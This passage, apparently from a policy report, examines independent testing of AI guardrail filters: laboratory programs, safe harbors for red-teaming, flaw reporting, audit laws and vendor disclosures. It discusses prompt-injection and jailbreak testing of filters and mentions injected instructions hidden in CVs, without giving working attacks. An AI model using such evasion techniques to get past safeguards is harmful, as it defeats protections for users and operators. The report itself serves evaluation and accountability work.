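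AMTSO's guidelines favor testing all of a product's protections together over testing one at a time, according to eWeek's *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*. By that standard, GuardionAI should have switched on more of its rivals' filters. But testing a single filter makes it easier to find which part of a product failed, so a buyer would ideally have results from both kinds of test.

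Some security specialists, including testers, have objected to AMTSO's membership, according to Surf Wiki, and NSS Labs named the organization in its unsuccessful competition lawsuit. Vendors have a stake in the rules for testing their own products. The standard's main protection is that laboratories, which may charge vendors for taking part, must disclose how they funded the test and any material conflicts of interest.

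Even a well-run test can leave out bad results. After a 2026 test, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives certified nine products that detect attacks on company computers. It publicly lists only the certified products and gives the others private feedback, according to AAP's *Nine Enterprise Security Solutions Certified in AV-Comparatives 2026 EDR Detection Validation Test*. A buyer can't tell whether an unlisted product failed or never took part.

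Vendors can also stop taking part in tests. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs an annual test of security products. The number of vendors taking part fell from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, and MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that MITRE may have made that year's test too hard. Palo Alto Networks has since joined a new program at SE Labs, a British laboratory. SE Labs will let analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester examine its evidence before it publishes results in January 2027. If vendors can choose their test, laboratories that depend on them have a reason not to make their tests too hard.

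### Laboratories that now test guardrails

At least two commercial laboratories have started testing programs for guardrail products. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) follows the AMTSO standard. The laboratory considered 18 products, including Model Armor, Lakera Guard and three that don't appear in the independent studies: Prisma AIRS, F5's filter and SentinelOne's Prompt Security. Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's filters aren't on the list.

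SecureIQLab planned to test products on their vendors' recommended default settings, using 24 kinds of attack and eight kinds of harmless message. The harmless messages are meant to be easy to misclassify, such as a security course that quotes a prompt injection or an invoice number that looks like a password. Vendors would have two weeks to dispute their results, and if the laboratory confirmed a configuration mistake, it would retest the product.

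SecureIQLab's rules for withdrawing are stricter than AV-Comparatives' rules for listing. A vendor can withdraw only if its product is outside the test's scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing wouldn't serve the public interest. The report would then list the product as "Participant, not tested" or "Tested, not published", so readers would at least know that a result was missing.

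SecureIQLab scores filters on logging as well as blocking, so a filter's score is not the share of attacks it blocked. A filter earns 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without logging, and 25% for one that it only logs. A filter that logged every attack but blocked none would score 25%.

SecureIQLab is funding the comparison, but it sells vendors the right to use the results in their marketing, and a vendor with a good score has more reason to buy. Palo Alto Networks' advertisement *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door* shows how useful a good score can be by contrasting the company's result in a SecureIQLab firewall test with the average. Yet the company's own contract forbids customers to publish tests of its products.

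The laboratory also does paid work for at least one vendor on its list, F5, which hired it to test F5 AI Guardrails against 19,679 attacks. According to TechTarget's *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026), adding the filter raised "LLM security effectiveness" from 19% to 97%. That summary gives no false positive rate, so a reader can't tell how many harmless messages the filter also blocked. SecureIQLab says it has no known conflicts of interest in how it selected vendors for the comparison. The F5 contract doesn't disprove this, but a buyer would want to know about it when reading F5's ranking.

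The other program is at NSS Labs, which published its method in April 2026. The tests include prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of an agent's tools, and the laboratory doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance (NSS Labs, *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection*, 2026). It doesn't intend to name a single winner, and it tests each product on the features that the vendor documents publicly. Testing documented features avoids penalizing a product for lacking something its vendor never promised, but it may make products hard to compare. F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrail products, supported the laboratory's white paper on guardrail testing (Knowles, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, 2026).

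SecureIQLab scheduled its comparison for publication on July 20, 2026, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). By early December, neither laboratory appeared to have published a comparison of guardrail products. The only public guardrail result from either seems to be the one F5 paid for.

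## How could outside evaluators be given protection and access?

A vendor could help outside testers at almost no cost by promising not to sue them. Letting them examine its training data would help far more, but at greater risk to its business. The table lists the main proposals from least to most demanding. They mainly concern developers of large language models, so they need some adapting for guardrail products.

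| Proposal | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | Fear of a lawsuit over good-faith testing | Account bans and criminal law |
| Promise not to suspend accounts | Loss of access halfway through a test | Low quotas and coarse verdicts |
| Research account with a higher quota | Months of waiting on a free plan | Silent product changes |
| Detailed scores and fixed versions | Unequal comparisons and tests that nobody can repeat | Contamination |
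| Supervised access to the model or its training data | Most of the doubt about contamination | The vendor's control over the terms of access |
| Mandatory assessment by an accredited body | The vendor's power to refuse | The assessor's dependence on the company that pays |

### A promise not to sue

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbor and a technical one. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

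Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy (its published rules for people who find flaws in its products). It agrees to treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and not to bring claims under section 1201 of the copyright law. It also waives any terms of use that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

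In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, stay away from other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that point in their policies. A researcher whose results embarrassed either company would have had to rely on that company to judge fairly.

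Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would not shield real attackers, as companies might fear, because protection depends on what a person did, as judged afterwards. Someone who slipped a prompt injection past a filter and stole customer data would have broken the rules and could still be sued. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court has time to look at the evidence.

A vendor's promise not to sue covers only civil claims. It doesn't protect a lab from prosecution, so the lab still couldn't test a filter with real images of child sexual abuse.

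For guardrail products, the draft wording also may not cover contractual bans on publishing test results, such as Palo Alto Networks'. It waives terms that would prohibit a researcher's "participation", and it's unclear whether a publication ban does so. A researcher could argue that a policy with a 90-day confidentiality period must allow publication afterwards. But that period applies to vulnerabilities, and a vendor could deny that a recall of 70% is a vulnerability. The safe harbor's delay would also conflict with the replication rules in AWS's and Google's contracts. A vendor could resolve both problems by adding a sentence that lets researchers publish their results and delay the risky details.

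### HackerOne's wording

HackerOne, which runs a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, offers an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that companies can adopt. It protects testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", provided the tester avoids harm and uses the findings mainly to promote the safety or security of the system or its users. This is broader than the Justice Department's policy on security research. For example, a filter that blocks patients' questions about breast scans is plausibly an unintended outcome, though it is not a security flaw.

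The company promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass its technical protections. It exempts them "on a limited basis" from terms that would interfere with the research. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions or the publication of results, so a cautious tester would ask about both.

It also protects only research that the tester reports to the company while the program is active. If a vendor closed its program during a six-month study, the lab could lose that protection. The duty to report is also awkward for a lab with a held-out test set, because the statement doesn't specify whether the lab can report only recall figures or must hand over the test messages if the vendor insists.

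The statement lists some conduct that may not count as good faith, including duplicating a system "to create a competing product or service". An ordinary benchmark run doesn't do this, but a university might if it trained its own open-weight filter on a vendor's verdicts. HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful.

A company that adopts the statement acknowledges in it that it can't authorize research on other parties' systems. If AWS adopted the wording, for instance, a lab could test Bedrock's filter under it, but not necessarily a third party's model running behind the filter. AWS also couldn't give permission on behalf of a hospital whose chatbot the filter protects. Testing the whole chatbot might therefore require permission from AWS, the model's owner and the hospital.

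Among companies with a guardrail product, OpenAI offers the clearest example of a safe harbor that covers more than security research. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, the company extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found its scope somewhat ambiguous, and a tester would want to know whether it includes the moderation API. They described the industry's other safe harbors at the time as limited to traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts.

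None of the four contracts compared earlier makes an exception for good-faith research. A vendor can still make one in its vulnerability disclosure policy, so a tester should also read that policy and check that it lists the filter among the systems it covers.

### A promise not to close accounts

A vendor that has promised not to sue can still close a tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers.

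Under the proposed technical safe harbor, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would offer an appeal when it restricts an account and restore any account it restricted by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

The concern about bad actors is harder to address here, because a vendor has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious messages are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance. Each organization would get its own access keys, decide which researchers could use them and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. A company that wanted to keep this decision could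 instead review suspensions afterwards, ideally with independent help and public criteria.

Guardrail vendors would take less risk than model developers by giving researchers access. A filter tested on its own returns only verdicts, so an impostor with a research account wouldn't get instructions for making a weapon. The impostor would learn which wordings get past the filter, but any paying customer can learn that too until the vendor notices.

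The promise would be most valuable to a customer such as the hospital, whose account protects a working chatbot. The draft covers "user accounts engaged in good faith research", which seems to include the hospital's account if the lab uses it. A vendor could remove the doubt by agreeing in writing to call the hospital before blocking anything.

### Where a tester sends the findings

Once a tester finds a flaw, somebody has to receive the report and act on it. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 coauthors, addresses this problem. According to Longpre and Appel's summary in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the paper proposes a standard report form, rewards for finding flaws, and a center that passes reports on to everyone affected.

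Testers use the form to report which system they used and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For flaws in a system's output, they should add statistics on how often the flaws occur. Identifying the violated policy is hard when a vendor keeps its labelling rules secret.

Many companies already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Longpre and Appel want companies to extend these to safety and trustworthiness problems. A guardrail vendor could, for example, pay for a report that its filter misses hate speech in Tamil. Bounties are a poor substitute for an audit, however, because they don't pay people for showing that a filter works as advertised.

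The coordination center would deal with flaws that several companies share. A trick that works on one language model often works on others, and the same is probably true of filters, some of which were built from the same open models. Today, a tester who finds such a trick may tell only one vendor. The center would work out who else needs to know. It would also help when one company's filter runs inside another's product and the tester can't see whose filter it is.

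The common objection that publishing such findings helps attackers is serious for a list of working attacks, and the usual 90 days of secrecy gives the vendor time to respond. The objection is much weaker for recall and false positive rates, because an attacker learns from them that some messages get through but not which ones. A vendor can update a hosted filter for every customer at once, but customers who run a filter on their own servers update it on their own schedule, so a longer delay before publication might make sense for them.

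Secrecy also harms customers, who keep relying on a filter that the tester and the vendor know to be weak. A sensible compromise would be to publish the figures immediately and the attacks later.

### Research accounts

In 2024, some AI companies ran programs that gave selected researchers deeper access or free credits. Longpre and colleagues reported that applicants often heard nothing back, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Companies that choose their own testers may favor friendly ones, even if they never ban a critic.

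Longpre and colleagues would leave the choice of evaluators to outside organizations. They suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that already distributed credits from AI companies to researchers. They acknowledged that a company could agree to work with only a few organizations and exclude those more critical of it.

For guardrail products, a research account would mainly help testers without money, because paying customers can usually send enough messages already. In most cases, free credits would therefore help more than special quotas.

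With a research account, the vendor can also see exactly which traffic belongs to the test, so the agreement should let the lab keep an ordinary account to check that the guardrail gives both accounts the same verdicts.

### Scores and fixed versions

Longpre and colleagues collected the views of researchers, who often wanted more detailed output than companies provided and continued access to a model that didn't change. For guardrail products, detailed scores would let a lab compare rival filters at the same false positive rate, which is often impossible with coarse verdicts. A fixed version would let a second lab repeat the test a few months later. Keeping an old version running would cost the vendor money, but Google already does this for a while with Model Armor.

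Vendors might object that rivals could use the scores to copy the product. A rival could send many messages, record the score for each, and train a new filter to give the same scores. Scores make this easier than yes-or-no verdicts do because each score shows how close a message is to the threshold.

Limiting the number of scores an evaluator can collect wouldn't reliably prevent copying, because Meta's first Llama Guard needed fewer labelled examples than a careful measurement of a low false positive rate requires. A rule about how the scores may be used, like HackerOne's, would protect vendors better, since they could enforce it if a suspiciously similar product appeared. OpenAI's experience also suggests that the risk is tolerable, since it gives detailed moderation scores to any developer for free. However, OpenAI doesn't depend on selling its filter, and a start-up with one product has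 more to lose.

### Looking at the training data under supervision

Black-box testing can't settle whether a filter was trained on a public test set, so somebody has to compare the test set with the training data. The vendor won't want to share its data, which may include customers' messages, and the tester won't want to share test messages it hopes to use again.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of closed systems has to protect the privacy of both sides. To check for contamination, the tester and the vendor could load their data onto a computer that neither can copy from, run an agreed matching program, and release only the results. The tester would learn which messages in a public set also appear in the training data, and could then score the filter on the rest.

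The program would probably miss some overlap, as filter developers' own searches have, and the tester would have to trust that the vendor loaded everything. An auditor could check that by requesting training records and interviewing the engineers, but that would require even more access.

Supervised access to the model itself would let a tester run unlimited messages through one version and study why it makes certain mistakes. A vendor could keep the model on its own premises and forbid copying. One bill in Congress would allow much the same arrangement for audits of large AI developers, who could require auditors to work on site and could restrict their note-taking.

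Showing a tester trade secrets gives the vendor some power over the tester, because the vendor can then more plausibly accuse the tester of revealing them. The agreement should therefore list what the tester must keep secret and explicitly exclude recall, false positive rates and the amount of overlap. If the vendor wants to read the draft before publication, it could have two weeks to point out secrets but no right to remove a bad score.

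### Laws that would make assessment compulsory

A vendor can refuse every arrangement described so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive action and industry plans on outside assessment. Nearly all the laws and bills that require assessment apply to the largest models, so they would mostly not cover guardrail vendors.

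Illinois went furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

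Filters fall far below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A filter with 8 billion parameters, built on a model that trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations,

or less than a hundredth of the threshold. A company that fine-tuned a much larger model into a filter could in principle cross it. But a product that returns only verdicts is hard to describe as general-purpose.

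The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an annual audit of any frontier developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. That body would report at least every six months.

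OpenAI and Google develop frontier models and have guardrail products, so audits under these laws might partly cover their filters. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess its safeguards, and a filter that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons is a safeguard. But the bill concerns catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would give an auditor no reason to check whether a hospital's filter blocks questions about the price of a breast scan.

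The House sent the bill to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse in January if the current Congress doesn't pass it. OpenAI supports parts of it, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The sponsors want a single national standard to prevent differing state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. If that standard displaced state audit laws, a state might find it harder to extend its audits to smaller products such as filters.

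Under another federal bill, described by Biometric Update, the Department of Energy would test frontier models itself, and developers who refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. In Massachusetts, the Senate passed a provision requiring independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version leaves it out. The two chambers have until January 5, 2027, to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

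### California's voluntary route

California passed two laws in September 2026 that define AI broadly enough to include a filter. Neither makes anyone undergo an audit.

California's *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognizing independent verification organizations. A guardrail vendor could hire one, and a favorable report would probably help sales. An earlier version gave developers a stronger incentive to seek certification, because if a certified AI system injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

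Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, an organization that backed the bill, has continued to promote voluntary certification in exchange for some protection from liability. A guardrail vendor could find this attractive. But a vendor that can choose its assessor, and may be able to keep a bad report private, can try other assessors until it gets a good one. If a certificate based on a weak assessment reduced the vendor's liability, injured people would find it harder to win compensation.

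The companion law creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers audits of the internal controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law, although Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law as applying to AI audits in general. A university lab that measures a filter's recall to inform buyers probably does not need to register, but one that certifies that a filter meets a California legal requirement may have to.

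Virginia, the remaining state in the Transparency Coalition's overview, told a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors. A bill could follow in 2027.

Two California bills on companion chatbots could do more for guardrail testing. They would require independent child-safety audits of the chatbots, and each had passed one chamber by August 2026, according to Steptoe (2026). An auditor checking whether a chatbot protects children would have good reason to test its filter. The audit requirement would fall on the chatbot's operator, who would have to get the filter vendor's cooperation.

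| Law or proposal | Who would face assessment | Would it reach a guardrail vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (law) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only one that also develops frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act (in House committees) | Large and very large frontier developers | Only one that also develops frontier models |
| Energy Department testing bill | Developers of frontier models | Only one that also develops frontier models |
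| Massachusetts Senate provision (in negotiation) | Developers of the most capable models | Probably not otherwise |
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody, unless they volunteer | Yes, if it volunteers |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody, but auditors must register | Only through audits tied to state law |
| Virginia HB 797 (law) | Nobody yet | Depends on later legislation |
| California companion chatbot bills | Chatbot operators | Indirectly, through its customers |

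The industry's own plans also focus on large models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also covers tests of safeguards on frontier models. Both could lead to useful methods for testing filters, but developers would still decide whether to give testers access.

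### Who pays the assessor?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and a small group of outside evaluators did much of the rest. Some of these outside evaluators received money from the developers they helped to evaluate, though the study could map only the funding that the organizations disclosed.

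Philanthropic funding can also create an apparent conflict of interest. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of lobbying for their sister organizations' income. For-profit evaluators can have conflicts too. Dan Hendrycks was involved in the for-profit evaluator Gray Swan while helping to draft a California AI safety bill, and Leicht thinks the conflict reduced support for the bill even though it was later resolved.

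The new laws deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 let an assessor accept a fee from the company it assesses, but not one that depends on the result. AB 1405 forbids auditors to review their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. The final law doesn't, so an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job with the company soon afterward.

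None of these rules removes an evaluator's wish to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act tries to create an opposing incentive for the bodies that assess the largest developers. They would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder to soften a draft under pressure. They could also lose their license if a model they had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice.

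A similar rule might work for guardrail products if assessors kept their license only when later tests confirmed their figures. An accredited laboratory that reported a recall of 95% would have more reason to choose its test set carefully if it could lose its license when an independent lab found 70%. The regulator would first have to rule out that the gap arose because the product had changed or the independent lab had used harder messages.

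Critics in Illinois questioned the auditors' competence as well as their independence. According to CNHI, the state's Senate Republican leader said of an early draft, "I don't see anything that would prohibit my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Lawmakers then clarified who could do the work, but the trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments about safety. That criticism applies less to filters because a laboratory can measure their recall and false positive rate, although someone still has to decide which messages are harmful.

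A law can also fail because it requires too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. One alternative the center describes is a single independent or semi-independent testing body. If a levy on vendors funded such a body to test guardrail products, no vendor could choose its own assessor. But a mistake in the body's method would affect every product's score, and buyers would have no second opinion.

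### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Better access would achieve little if vendors ignored the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to 449 outside evaluation reports on frontier models. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and linked to the finding.

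Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as unanswered, because a developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The study is also about frontier models. Guardrail vendors could do better, since correcting a filter is their main business, but release notes as brief as Google's for Model Armor would make this hard to check.

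Governments didn't do much with the findings either. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of a broader group of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures, like those in food safety and transport, for responding to findings and checking that companies have fixed the problems.

A guardrail tester can do some of this without a new law. Suppose the lab finds 30 harmful messages of the same kind that get past the hospital's filter. It could report 10 to the vendor, keep the other 20 secret, and test all 30 on the filter again after 90 days. If the filter now catches the 10 but still misses most of the 20, the vendor has probably patched the reported examples without fixing the weakness. The lab needs its account to stay open for the second test, and it needs permission to publish what it finds.

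## What should vendors disclose, and what can buyers require?

Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask the vendor how often its filter makes mistakes. Vendors often respond with certificates, most of which concern how the company protects data and manages risk.

### What certificates cover

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists Lakera Guard in its registry of cloud services. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Lakera Guard* (2025) puts the product at Level 1, which means that Lakera assessed its own security controls by answering yes, no or "not applicable" to a list of questions. The entry dates from September 2025, the month Check Point bought Lakera, so some of the answers may be out of date.

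A SOC 2 report is stronger evidence because an outside accountant writes it. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add other subjects. One of these, "processing integrity", covers whether a system processes data completely and correctly by the company's own objectives. This could include a filter's accuracy if the vendor made a certain level of recall an objective, so a buyer should check which objectives the report covers.

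ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them and keep its procedures under review. AWS's *Advancing AI trust with new responsible AI tools, capabilities, and resources* (2024) reports that AWS is certified to this standard for services that include Bedrock, and announces a new filter for toxic images in Bedrock Guardrails. The certificate is some evidence that AWS has a procedure for testing such a filter, but it doesn't include the test results.

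### A service card and a transparency note

AWS and Microsoft also publish documents about individual AI products, which are more useful to a tester. AWS calls its documents service cards, and a batch it announced in December 2024 didn't include one for Bedrock Guardrails (AWS, 2024). AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Toxicity Detection* (2023), the card for a related product, shows what a card for a filter could contain. It describes a service that detects abusive speech in recordings, such as voice chat in games.

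AWS tested the service on harmless speech from 65 demographic groups, and it correctly passed at least 94% of the samples from every group. AWS also tested it on artificial statements about 13 identity groups. With the threshold at 0.6, the service correctly labelled the toxicity of at least 61% of the statements about each group.

From these results, AWS estimates that over five turns of a conversation the service would detect an abusive speaker 90% of the time and penalize a harmless one 23% of the time, a rate AWS describes as low. Many game companies would disagree, since it means wrongly flagging almost one harmless player in four, but they can object only because AWS published the number.

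The card also contains what looks like a mistake. It suggests higher thresholds for customers who want a more inclusive environment, but the service flags speech only when the score exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold would let more abuse through.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, as it stood in November 2024, defines the filter's categories and severity levels and names eight supported languages, but gives no error rates. Microsoft says customers' uses vary too much for any "universally applicable estimate of accuracy". That is true, but AWS gives its customers much the same warning and still publishes figures for named tests.

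Microsoft's definitions are also unclear. The note defines hate as an attack on a person or group based on attributes such as race or religion. Its example of a correct detection, "you are an idiot", refers to no such attribute, so a tester can't tell whether to count that flag as correct or as a false positive.

The note advises customers to start with about 50 examples per category, which is enough to find gross failures but not to choose between two similar filters.

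### What a useful disclosure would contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar and colleagues, is the best-known proposal for this kind of disclosure. Developers would publish a short record with each model, covering its version, intended uses, training and test data, and error rates for different groups at a stated threshold. One of the paper's two sample cards described the toxicity classifier behind Perspective API, so the idea has applied to commercial filters from the start.

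A more recent proposal, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers of large models on what they disclose. Its questions are specific. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, for example, Amazon scored zero on a question about how users of a company's main products learn that their data trains its models. Amazon had answered that it doesn't train on prompts sent to Bedrock, but it hadn't listed the sources of usage data that it does train on.

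The table adapts these ideas to guardrail products.

| What to disclose | What a tester could do with it | Existing example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Version and release date | Repeat a test on the same product | Google's numbered versions of Model Armor |
| Categories and labelling rules | Tell a mistake from a policy | Meta's published rules for the first Llama Guard |
| Sources of training data | Avoid test sets that the filter has learned from | The Foundation Model Transparency Index |
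| Languages, with results for each | Decide which languages to test first | Microsoft's list of eight languages, though it has no results |
| Recall and false positive rate, with the test data and threshold | Check the figures and compare products | Model cards; AWS's card for toxic speech |
| Known failures | Avoid rediscovering documented gaps | Google's notice that Model Armor doesn't decode Base64 |
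| Change log | Know when an old result has expired | Lakera's notes on its packaged filter |

Each of these items already has an example or a detailed proposal, which weakens the argument that disclosure is impractical. Training data is the hardest for vendors to disclose, because some of it comes from customers or from attacks they would rather not describe. But the names of the public datasets used in training would be enough to start a contamination check.

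Languages need their own row because guardrails may support fewer of them than the model they protect. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) describes a language model that supports more than 200 languages, but AWS intends the model's built-in guardrails for only 15. A company that launched a Thai chatbot because the model supports more than 200 languages would be using the guardrails outside their intended use.

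Vendors can also game a disclosure by picking an easy test set, reporting recall without false positives, or reporting only the best result. AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. The claim omits the threshold, the test data and how many harmless items the filter blocked, and "up to" makes it compatible with much worse results. A standard form that required both error rates at the default setting, on at least one test set that someone else chose, would make selective reporting harder. Cards also go out of date. The toxic speech card describes the service as of November 2023. Vendors should therefore have to date each card and keep it updated.

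### What Bluesky's public records made possible

Most companies keep their filters' decisions private. The social network Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts, and the posts are also public. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used these records to audit the service. The researchers collected about 10.7 million labels from 2025, then judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random posts by hand.

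The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts in their sample. The sample contained roughly equal numbers from nine categories, but about 70% of the labels in the full collection are for pornography, on which the researchers always agreed with Bluesky. Weighting each category by how often Bluesky uses its label raises precision to about 95%. Precision for "rude" posts was only 51%, partly because the researchers saw replies without the surrounding conversation.

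They judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. All six were among the ten harmful posts in categories that Bluesky mostly labels automatically. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17, which were in categories such as threats and rudeness, where human moderators mainly look at posts that users report.

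The researchers also used the public records to find out why the automatic system missed things. Bluesky sends images to a commercial filter from Hive, which returns scores for about a hundred visual categories. Bluesky's software then turns the scores into labels, using rules that Bluesky published in 2024. Singh and colleagues ran 336 labelled images through Hive and the published rules, which flagged 93% of them, so the rules seem close to what Bluesky uses.

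The researchers then took 336 unlabelled images that resembled the labelled ones. Bluesky's published rules flagged 47, and the researchers judged 36 of the rest harmful. In 22 of these, Hive had given a relevant category a score of at least 0.55 but below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, Hive had given a relevant category a high score, but Bluesky had no rule for that category. Without the published rules, an outsider would probably have blamed Hive for all 36, and Bluesky might have replaced the filter when it needed to change the settings.

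Lower thresholds would also flag more harmless images, and the study didn't measure how many. Some of the 22 near misses weren't very close. In one category, the typical score was 0.28 below the threshold. Hive made the work harder by limiting ordinary developers to 100 requests a day and giving them a different version from the one large customers can use.

A hospital can't publish its patients' messages, so it can't copy Bluesky's approach completely. It could still publish its thresholds and rules, along with monthly counts of flags and staff reversals. Outsiders could then check whether the settings matched the hospital's stated policy, but they couldn't measure recall.

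### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. Article 25(4) requires these companies and their suppliers of tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will provide. The help must be enough for the company to meet its own duties under the Act. The article seems to cover a filter built into a high-risk product, such as one that the seller of a recruiting tool buys to catch instructions like "rank this candidate first" hidden in CVs.

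It is less clear how much the vendor would have to disclose. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a supplier must at least provide any information relevant to compliance that the buyer can't reasonably get for itself. This reading would help most with training data, because a buyer can measure a filter's recall but can't find out what the filter was trained on. Each request must also relate to a specific duty. For example, the Article 15 duty on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity would justify questions about error rates and known attacks. Schnurr would let buyers ask for more when a component has a large effect on the system's risks, as a filter often does.

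The public gets no information under the article. Suppliers may consider performance figures commercially sensitive, and Schnurr suggests that they share such information under confidentiality agreements. Each new buyer would then have to request the same figures. For the most sensitive material, he suggests having a trusted third party check the information and report only its conclusion. That arrangement would work well for comparing a filter's training data with public test sets.

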